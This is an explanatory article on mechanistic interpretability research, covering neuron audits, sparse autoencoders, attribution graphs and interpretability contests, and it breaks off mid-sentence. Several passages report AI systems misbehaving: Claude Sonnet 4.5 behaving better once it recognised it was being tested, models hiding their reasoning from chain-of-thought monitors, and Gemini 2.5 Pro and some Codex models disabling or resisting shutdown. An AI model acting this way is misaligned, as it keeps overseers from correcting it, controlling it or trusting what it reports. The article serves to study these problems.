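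Here g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g works as a gate that controls how much of u gets through. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. In the second case, the neuron adds the opposite vector to the running total, which can have a quite different effect.

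The audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The share is lower for whole neurons, because each has two poles. If having one main job at one pole is independent of having one at the other, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons may have two jobs in all. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2–4% not yet understood would be about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

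The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the description of each neuron from one subject to several related ones. When the team examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

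Researchers can set the threshold in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 40 and exceeds 20 on only 50 tokens in a million. A researcher who looks at everything above half the maximum sees those 50 tokens, while one who looks at the top 0.1% sees 1,000, most of them with much weaker activations. Researchers also have to decide what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata admits all this, calls the audit preliminary and says that reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

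The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 can't be compared to show how much understanding has improved, because they come from different models and measure different things. The first is the share of neurons whose labels passed a prediction test, while the second is based on an estimate of how many jobs each pole has. A neuron with one job could still fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 described it badly or failed to predict how strongly it would activate.

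Hindustan Times gave a somewhat fairer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. This standard differs from the one applied to the same model in 2023, so the result doesn't show how many labels would now score above 0.7.

### Objections and a companion paper

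Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reported that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. The definition is loose, as the thresholds show, but this matters less if a label leads to correct predictions about new text.

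Nanda's concern about combinations of neurons is harder to answer. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might help to represent a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A model with 1.6 million neurons has about 1.3 trillion pairs, and a list of labels for individual neurons doesn't describe what any pair represents.

Newsroom America (2026), in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, cited two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

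Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose a label for each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles holds about 100 bits of information, roughly a short sentence. All the labels together would hold about 330 million bits, less than a thousandth of the roughly 500 billion bits in the weights, at 16 bits per weight. This comparison doesn't measure understanding, since much of the information in the weights may not matter, but it shows how someone could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still be missing most of the detail. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

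Goodfire published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. To address the problem of weak activations, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from the neurons in these MLPs in every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

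Loss falls so slowly as models grow that a 2.9% increase is what one would expect from making a model about 30% smaller, given the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia models. The comparison is rough because the models are very different, but it suggests that the weak activations do something, even if a strong activation usually matters much more.

Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

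- Detection. A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. The judge predicted strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real ones. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a replacement could repair.
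- Synthesis. A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most useful of the three for judging an explanation, because it measures the effect on the model as well as the match between two sets of numbers. The detection test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case it finds.

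The paper is also more cautious than the essay. It accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and groups each neuron's important activations into "modes" by which earlier parts of the model drive them and which later parts use them. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "tornado". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

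Evidence from outside Goodfire followed on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. So a fact may be spread across many neurons even if its parts can be read one by one.

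Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

All these figures depend on the text that researchers feed to the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of the field was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, including those outside the training data. A neuron's label might be accurate for 10 billion tokens of ordinary text but fail on the secret phrase that a sponsor concerned about safety cares about.

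### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Sparse autoencoders were meant to untangle neurons, so they are less necessary if neurons are less tangled than researchers thought. Arora and colleagues strengthened the case that they are less necessary by showing that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so an explanation in neurons need not be longer than one in autoencoder features.

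Researchers usually score an autoencoder by the share of the variance in a model's activations that it reconstructs. If an activation vector lies 10 units from the average and the reconstruction misses it by 6, the unexplained share is 6²/10², or 36%, and the explained share is 64%. Squaring makes the result look better, since the error is still 60% of the vector's distance from the average. The autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance.

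Counts of features can mislead too. The largest of those autoencoders had 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated in a large sample of text. It also lacked features for some things the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah of Anthropic described such missing features as one of the field's next obstacles.

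Another way to measure what the tools leave unexplained is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it performs. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using an autoencoder that found 16 million patterns, which OpenAI called "oft-interpretable". The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A judge who wanted an explanation of GPT-4's behaviour would have to accept an explanation of a much weaker model, which still ran most of GPT-4's own layers.

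The features also vary from one autoencoder to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only around 30% of them matched. This doesn't make the others false, since two accurate descriptions of a network can pick out different things. But it weakens the claim that features are the network's own units, and it means two entrants in a contest could submit quite different lists of features.

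Labels for features have the same weaknesses as labels for neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that could also activate on vaguely religious text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simplest method is a linear probe, which learns one direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. The team compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on a few autoencoder features. The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the probes on features did noticeably worse. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

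This result counts against using autoencoders as detectors when people already know what to look for. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. Researchers also still work on autoencoders, and the public catalogue Neuronpedia lists them for Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models, including a later set from Google DeepMind itself.

### Tracing one answer

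An attribution graph uses features to trace how a model produced one particular token. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 and used it for the Dallas and Austin example. To build a graph, a researcher works through these steps:

1. Choose a prompt and an output token, run the model and record everything it computes.
2. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can write to all the later ones.
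3. Calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one, and add it back as an error node. The substitute then gives exactly the same answer as the model on this prompt.
4. Fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, at their recorded values.
5. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
6. Discard the parts with little influence, group similar features by hand and label the groups.
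7. Test the result by changing features in the real model.

Step 4 makes step 5 simple. Once the attention patterns are fixed, a head only copies information in fixed proportions, so the contribution of feature s to feature t is

a(s) × w(s,t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s,t) is a constant for that prompt. The contributions add up to the total input of t, apart from a fixed offset. Suppose the score for "Austin" receives 3 from the Texas features, 2.5 from "say a capital", 1 directly from Dallas, 1.5 from minor features and 2 from error nodes. The graph then traces 8 of the 10 points to features and leaves 2 unexplained. These numbers are invented, but error nodes appear in every real graph, and nobody can say what they represent.

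The error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Without the error nodes, the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same output as the model in only about half of cases.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also leaves out why heads attend where they do. In GPT-2's name circuit, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". A graph with fixed patterns would show that the name movers copied "Mary" but not why they attended to it, which is most of what needs explaining.

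Anthropic's researchers addressed this later in 2025. A head decides how much to attend to a position by multiplying information from the two positions together, so they could split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × w(i,j)

Here a(i) and b(j) are the activations of features at the two positions, and w(i,j) comes from the head's weights. This can show why a head attended to a particular word, but the number of feature pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs. Another improvement is to trace neurons instead of features, as Arora and colleagues did. Neurons are the model's own units, so tracing them avoids reconstruction error.

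Graphs have produced discoveries. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often select words several tokens before writing them, although they produce one token at a time. But the success rate of about a quarter that Lindsey and colleagues reported rests on their own judgement of prompts they chose rather than sampled at random. Each success also explains only one answer to one prompt.

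### Training a model to be readable

In November 2025 OpenAI researchers instead trained language models to be easier to understand from the start. Training forces nearly all the weights in these weight-sparse transformers to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside it was held at its average activation. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

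One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit is small enough to describe in full:

1. One neuron in the first MLP detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the string, and the model outputs the matching mark.

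The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove the circuit. Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. From this, the researchers predicted that a long enough text could dilute the signal and make the model get the depth wrong.

This comes much closer to fully explaining a behaviour than a set of labels does, but only for small models on easy tasks. Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones to reach the same ability. The approach also doesn't directly help explain a model that already exists. OpenAI's researchers have tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a change in the sparse model has a matching effect in the ordinary one, but this work is at an early stage.

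### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, replace the list of features with ordinary text. One language model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

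This avoids having to label millions of features, and the result is easy to read. However, a description can help rebuild a vector even if some of its details are false. The first model may add plausible details that aren't in the activation, and the two models could come to use words differently from how a human reader would understand them.

Anthropic therefore also tested the descriptions in an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to find the motive without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions cover what the model represents at one point, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, but they don't show which weights produced that suspicion or how it affects the answer.

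### The figures side by side

| Tool and model | Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron labels, GPT-2 XL (2023) | 1.7% | Neurons whose label scored above 0.7 | About half the variation, even for a label that just passes |
| Neuron audit, Qwen3-32B (2026) | About 90% | Poles that seem to have one main job | How neurons work together |
| Simulated neurons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 73% | Repairable damage that a description repairs | Weak activations |
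| Sparse autoencoder, GPT-4 (2024) | About 10% | Training compute of an equally good model | Whatever the rebuilt activations miss |
| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | About 25% | Prompts tried that gave satisfying insight | Error nodes and the reasons for attention |
| Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | 16 times smaller | Circuit size compared with ordinary models | Models that people actually use |
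| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | 12–15% | Audits that found a hidden motive | How the model computes its answer |

A result in one row of the table can't substitute for a result in another. An entrant with a correct label for every neuron in Llama 3.1 would still have to trace the answer "Austin" by finding the neurons that mattered for that prompt, of which Arora and colleagues' search returned 257, and showing how they affect one another. To explain the behaviour "names the capital of the state containing a given city", the entrant would have to do this for a whole set of cities and show that the account passes a faithfulness test on cities that weren't used to build it. Of the tools in the table, only the weight-sparse transformers have produced circuits that researchers tested in this way across a whole task, and those tasks were about as simple as closing a quotation mark.

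## Whether a full explanation is needed

Current tools explain a few simple tasks in small models and fragments of what large models do. Whether that is enough depends on what people want an explanation for. The main argument for completeness is about safety:

1. A model may have a dangerous behaviour that is very rare, or that it hides when someone tests it.
2. Only an account of the whole mechanism can rule such a behaviour out.
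3. A partial explanation therefore gives no assurance that the model is safe.

### Behaviour that tests miss

There is good evidence for the first premise. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

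That figure is approximate, because the direction might also have contained something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

More tests would not have helped, because passing a large random sample of tests does not show that failures are rare if the model treats tests differently from other inputs. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, which has some use but is obviously unreliable.

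Developers also read a model's chain of thought, but it may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Ruling a behaviour out

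In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic set out the second premise as a hope. He wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input. Machine-learning researchers normally measure averages, which support much weaker claims. Nobody can check every input individually, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of only 20 tokens. A model has far fewer features than possible inputs, so a researcher with a complete list of features might be able to check those instead. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

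An explanation based on features works only if researchers can consider the features more or less independently. Otherwise, as with a list of neuron labels, there are too many combinations to examine, since 30 million features form about 4.5 × 10²¹ groups of three.

A developer can rule out some behaviours without understanding the model. For example, the developer can stop a model from ever printing a particular token by having the software ignore that token's score, or stop an agent from emailing customers by giving it no access to email. Research on AI control, which aims to keep even a hostile model from doing damage, relies mostly on limits of this kind. But they only work for behaviours that can be defined by the model's output. Lying can't be defined this way, because the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents as true.

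A complete account of the mechanism may not be enough either. Consider a ten-line program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is a whole number greater than 2. Any programmer could explain every line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that the program would never find an answer. The second premise is wrong about behaviours that a developer can block from outside. For lying and similar behaviours, even a full explanation would only be the starting point for an argument about what the model will never do.

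### What a partial explanation is worth

The conclusion holds if "assurance" means certainty, but weaker evidence is still worth having. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal. A test detects 80% of such goals and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that have none. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

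A second test with the same error rates would lower it to about 0.5% if the two tests make independent mistakes, but would not lower it at all if both tests miss the same models.

Neel Nanda makes a similar case for combining methods in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda used to think that interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processes. Nanda now argues that this reasoning holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods, because its tools also miss things and a model might learn to evade them. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will reach it for AI far more capable than people.

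Five independent tests that each miss 20% of hidden goals would together miss only about 0.03%. But tests of the same model are unlikely to be independent, especially if the model is trying to evade all of them. This is a good reason to combine very different methods and not to trust the product of their error rates.

A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested another use for an incomplete explanation. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the remaining 0.1%. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it tries to explain. Nanda also worried about the part people think they understand, because the exact strength of a feature can carry information nobody has noticed.

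The suggestion to deploy only the explained part of a model is sound in principle, because the developer then doesn't need to know what the rest did. But the explained part has to work as a model on its own, and GPT-4 became much weaker when OpenAI replaced its activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

### The case for aiming at everything

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives two main reasons, neither of which depends on proving that a model is safe.

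Gao's first reason is that knowing the mechanism makes it easier to tell hypotheses apart. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values, but each printout is only a small and possibly misleading clue. With a debugger, which lets them inspect the program as it runs, they often find at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Knowing the mechanism should help most when an honest model and a scheming one would behave the same way.

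The second reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works can better judge which changes will break it.

A reader of Gao's essay added that if developers find an internal signal of bad intentions and train the model until the signal disappears, the model may keep the intentions but stop producing the signal. If the developers understood where the intentions came from, they might be able to remove the cause.

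Olah starts with small parts because researchers easily find what they expect to find. For example, they can train a probe that detects dog heads from one layer of an image model, even if the model has no dog-head detector until a later layer. The probe works because the earlier layer already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well.

To measure success, Gao would replace a model's activations with those predicted from explanations of its features, and would test the circuits with causal scrubbing or something like it. The model should perform as well as before in both tests. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, but thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress. A milestone would be an interpretable GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models.

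Gao compares two circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty as evidence of progress. GPT-2's name circuit has about 1,660 channels, from 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, and doesn't cover the MLPs. A circuit in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models has only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI trained the second model to be readable.

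Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but doesn't name a result that would show it. The most informative evidence would be how models that weren't trained to be readable score on the strict tests over the next few years. If those scores stayed at zero while simpler methods kept working on each new generation of models, the case for the ambitious programme would be much weaker.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

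Amodei's 2025 essay described a more modest goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The word "most" allows for some problems to go undetected. Amodei separately bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). The essay gives no detection rate for either the goal or the bet.

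As of early December 2026, Anthropic uses interpretability routinely, but there is little evidence that it reliably detects most problems. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. In the same update, it retired the roadmap's alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. None of the current goals repeats the 2027 target. In the auditing game with natural language autoencoders, the AI auditor found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts.

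Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its earlier main aim of understanding networks fully by breaking them into readable components. On 3 December, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of real incidents. The team still does some basic research.

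In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the essay's claim that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and lists interpretability among the fields that would benefit. In 2025 Amodei had described a race between interpretability and models' growing intelligence, and the new essay suggests that safety research as a whole is behind.

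### The case for settling for less

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its aim of complete reverse-engineering during 2025. One reason was that autoencoders left persistent errors. Another was that networks compensate for missing parts, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Agents and long chains of thought had also made model behaviour more complicated, and models designed to be readable still cost far too much to compete with the best ordinary models.

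The team thinks networks have some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded mostly with the clear structure.

The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models where success would be real evidence of progress towards safer AI. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The team tries simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over shutting down. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

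This diagnosis was quick and convincing, and it didn't require looking at any activations. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist shutdown when given the clearer instruction. This supports Gao's second argument, because an explanation of one model's confusion may not apply to the next model.

The pragmatic side defines success as solving important tasks, even with a very incomplete understanding. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda argued that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if other methods fill the gaps. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on such tasks. It also admits that its approach will appeal less to people who expect powerful AI to arrive much later or to be very different from today's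 language models.

Critics worry that researchers will pursue the tasks instead of trying to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability work has to beat simple baselines, the work that scores well survives, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Google DeepMind recognises a related danger, that a lie detector which only picks up thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

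Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious programme more firmly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using these to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. They also argue that because models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, the organisation of the parts must matter more than any single part.

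This argument isn't decisive, because backup parts could have the same effect, and researchers have traced some of those one by one. Cammarata's audit, published 17 months later, also counts against the idea that individual neurons make no sense. But Hendrycks and Hiscott say that support for the field should depend on its track record, and they considered its returns so far roughly nonexistent. By that standard, a series of useful results on current models should change their minds. The Sonnet 4.5 result was useful, but Google DeepMind classes it as control of a model's internals that involves little understanding.

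### Who has to understand

One possible goal is for a single person to be able to answer any question about a model. A reader of Gao's essay objected that this is impossible, because models contain more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time to look things up doesn't fully solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, they also have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. A less certain answer might be good enough, but parts such as GPT-2's backup heads and negative name movers make even that difficult to get in practice.

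A team could divide the reading. Spending one minute on each of the 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B would take one person about 55,000 hours, or 27 working years, so a team of 100 could finish in under four months. But each member would know only 1% of the model, and someone would still have to work out how the parts interact. Aircraft engineers can specialise because they design components to affect one another only in specified ways. In a transformer, every layer can read whatever the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so a specialist in one layer can't safely ignore the others.

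Olah hopes that networks are organised in ways that reduce how much has to be explained. Features often come in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a neuron for each of 10,000 tokens in 50 languages, one rule with two variables would describe all 500,000 of them.

The remaining option is for an AI system to read the network for people. Olah compares this to the four colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians proved it with a computer, and no person can check the proof by hand. Olah finds this option unsatisfying and also asks why anyone should trust the AI that does the reading. If it shares the flaws of the model it examines, interpretability will tend to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

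One way to reduce the problem is to separate finding an explanation from checking it. Mathematicians later verified the four colour theorem with a general-purpose proof checker, so a sceptic only has to trust the checker. Similarly, an AI could propose an explanation of a network, and a short, readable program could test it by patching activations or scoring predictions. The AI's honesty would then matter less, although the program would catch only the errors its tests cover.

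### How long an explanation can be

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main theoretical objection is that an explanation short enough for a person to work with is probably too short to describe an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation would be perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough, they argue, engineers could probably have built something much smaller.

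Description length makes the objection more exact. Let f be the function that a network computes, and let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The network's weights and a few lines of code to run them form a program that computes f, so K(f) can't be much larger than the weights file. A full explanation must also let someone compute f, so it can't be much shorter than K(f).

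A huge file can have a short description. The first trillion digits of π take up more than 400 gigabytes, but a program of less than a kilobyte can produce them. Language models are different because they memorise facts that don't follow from one another. If a model has memorised ten million independent facts at 20 bits each, K(f) is at least 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, which is about 12,500 pages of text. So a paragraph can't fully explain such a model. But 25 megabytes is 1/40,000 of a terabyte, so this argument doesn't show that a full explanation of a one-terabyte network has to be nearly as long as the network. Nobody knows K(f) for a large model, and no general method can calculate it.

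An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed to be wrong on some inputs. Let L(ε) be the length of the shortest explanation that fails on at most a share ε of inputs. L(0) equals K(f), and L(ε) falls as ε rises. If Google DeepMind is right that networks combine clear structure with a long tail of messy rules, a short explanation is correct for most inputs, and most of a full explanation's length is needed for the last few per cent. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that the danger is often in those last few per cent.

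However, a dangerous exception can have a short description. For example, a system might receive 20 yes-or-no answers and report whether the number of yeses is odd, but give the wrong report for one secret combination. A table of all its outputs would contain 1,048,576 bits. The odd-or-even rule takes a few dozen bits and is wrong on one input in about a million. Adding the secret combination takes 20 more bits and makes the explanation complete. Finding that combination is hard, because someone who can only try inputs would need about half a million attempts on average.

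An explanation of a large model could therefore leave out millions of harmless quirks and still include the few exceptions that matter for safety. But a person or program would have to examine the quirks to know which were harmless.

An explanation as long as the weights saves no bits, so by this measure it explains nothing. ARC's surprise accounting is more lenient, since even a lookup table is acceptable if nothing shorter exists. Length also isn't all that matters to a reader. A program's source code, with its comments, can be longer than the compiled file, yet programmers learn far more from it. They can go straight to the function they care about.

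One way to judge an explanation is to measure how much of it someone has to read to answer a given question. Someone using a well-organised database has to read very little of it, however large it is. For a network, the reader also needs a guarantee that the unread parts of the explanation don't change the answer. An explanation as long as the network itself could be very useful if it included such guarantees and a simple program could check them. Without them, a reader who wanted to be sure of the answer would have to read the whole explanation.

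## Contests in which the organisers know the answer

A judge who doesn't know how a network works has to test an explanation indirectly. Some contest organisers make judging easier by choosing the answer first. They train a network on a secret rule, plant a flaw in it or give it a hidden goal, then challenge entrants to find the rule, flaw or goal. The judge can compare each entry with the known answer.

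### A secret rule for handwritten digits

Stephen Casper of MIT set two challenges of this kind in February 2023. He chose the networks himself to prevent cherry-picking. Entrants had to work out the secret rule behind the training labels, write it as a short program, and explain with evidence how the network carried it out. Casper and Neel Nanda together promised $750 to charity for the first solution to each challenge. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both, after roughly 24 working hours on each and a few more days of testing.

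The first network was a small image classifier that Casper trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The secret rule labelled about half the images 0 and the rest 1, regardless of which digit they showed. The network labelled 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper's hints included a picture of a handwritten 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They plotted the layer's activations for each image along the two directions of greatest variation, and the images formed a V. Those that the network labelled 0 were at the corner, and those it labelled 1 were along the two arms. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron. Some looked like a 1 and others like the photographic negative of a 1. The hint picture was at the far end of one arm, and its negative was on the other arm.

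This suggested that the network measures how similar an image is to the hint picture. After some trial and error they settled on the score

S = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image, from 0 to 1, and cᵢ is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture. Predicting 0 for middling scores and 1 for very high or very low ones matched the network's answer on 96.2% of images.

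Casper's actual rule used the distance D = Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|, with the label 0 for middling distances and 1 for small or large ones. If every pixel of the hint picture is fully black or fully white, then

D = Σcᵢ − 2S

so the two rules are the same except where the hint picture has grey pixels.

The network carries out the rule using 48 neurons to detect the 1 and another 31 to detect its negative. The other 121 do nothing useful. If either group is active enough, the network assigns the image to class 1. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn switched off the detectors for the negative, the network's accuracy on images resembling the negative fell to chance. Switching off the detectors for the 1 barely affected those images. They first tried setting the activations to zero, but this pushed almost every image into class 1 because the negative detectors' resting level is below zero, so they used each neuron's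 lowest observed value instead. Under causal scrubbing, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for the field but regretted giving a picture as a hint, because it let another person find the rule just by playing with the model. Matching the answer key therefore doesn't prove that an entrant looked inside the network, which is why the rules also called for a mechanism.

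### The challenge solved with an asterisk

The second network was a one-layer transformer. It received two whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it was right on 98.6% of all of them. The secret rule starts with z = 0 and has five steps:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3 to z.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
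3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For example, when x and y are both 50, the first step does nothing, the second gives −2 and the third gives −6. The fourth raises this to −0.5, so the answer is 0.

The network does nothing of the kind. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that its attention hardly mattered. When they fixed each head's attention at its average, the network still gave the right label for 92.7% of pairs. With attention fixed, each number simply adds its own vector to the running total, and only two directions in that total matter. The network is then roughly equivalent to this test:

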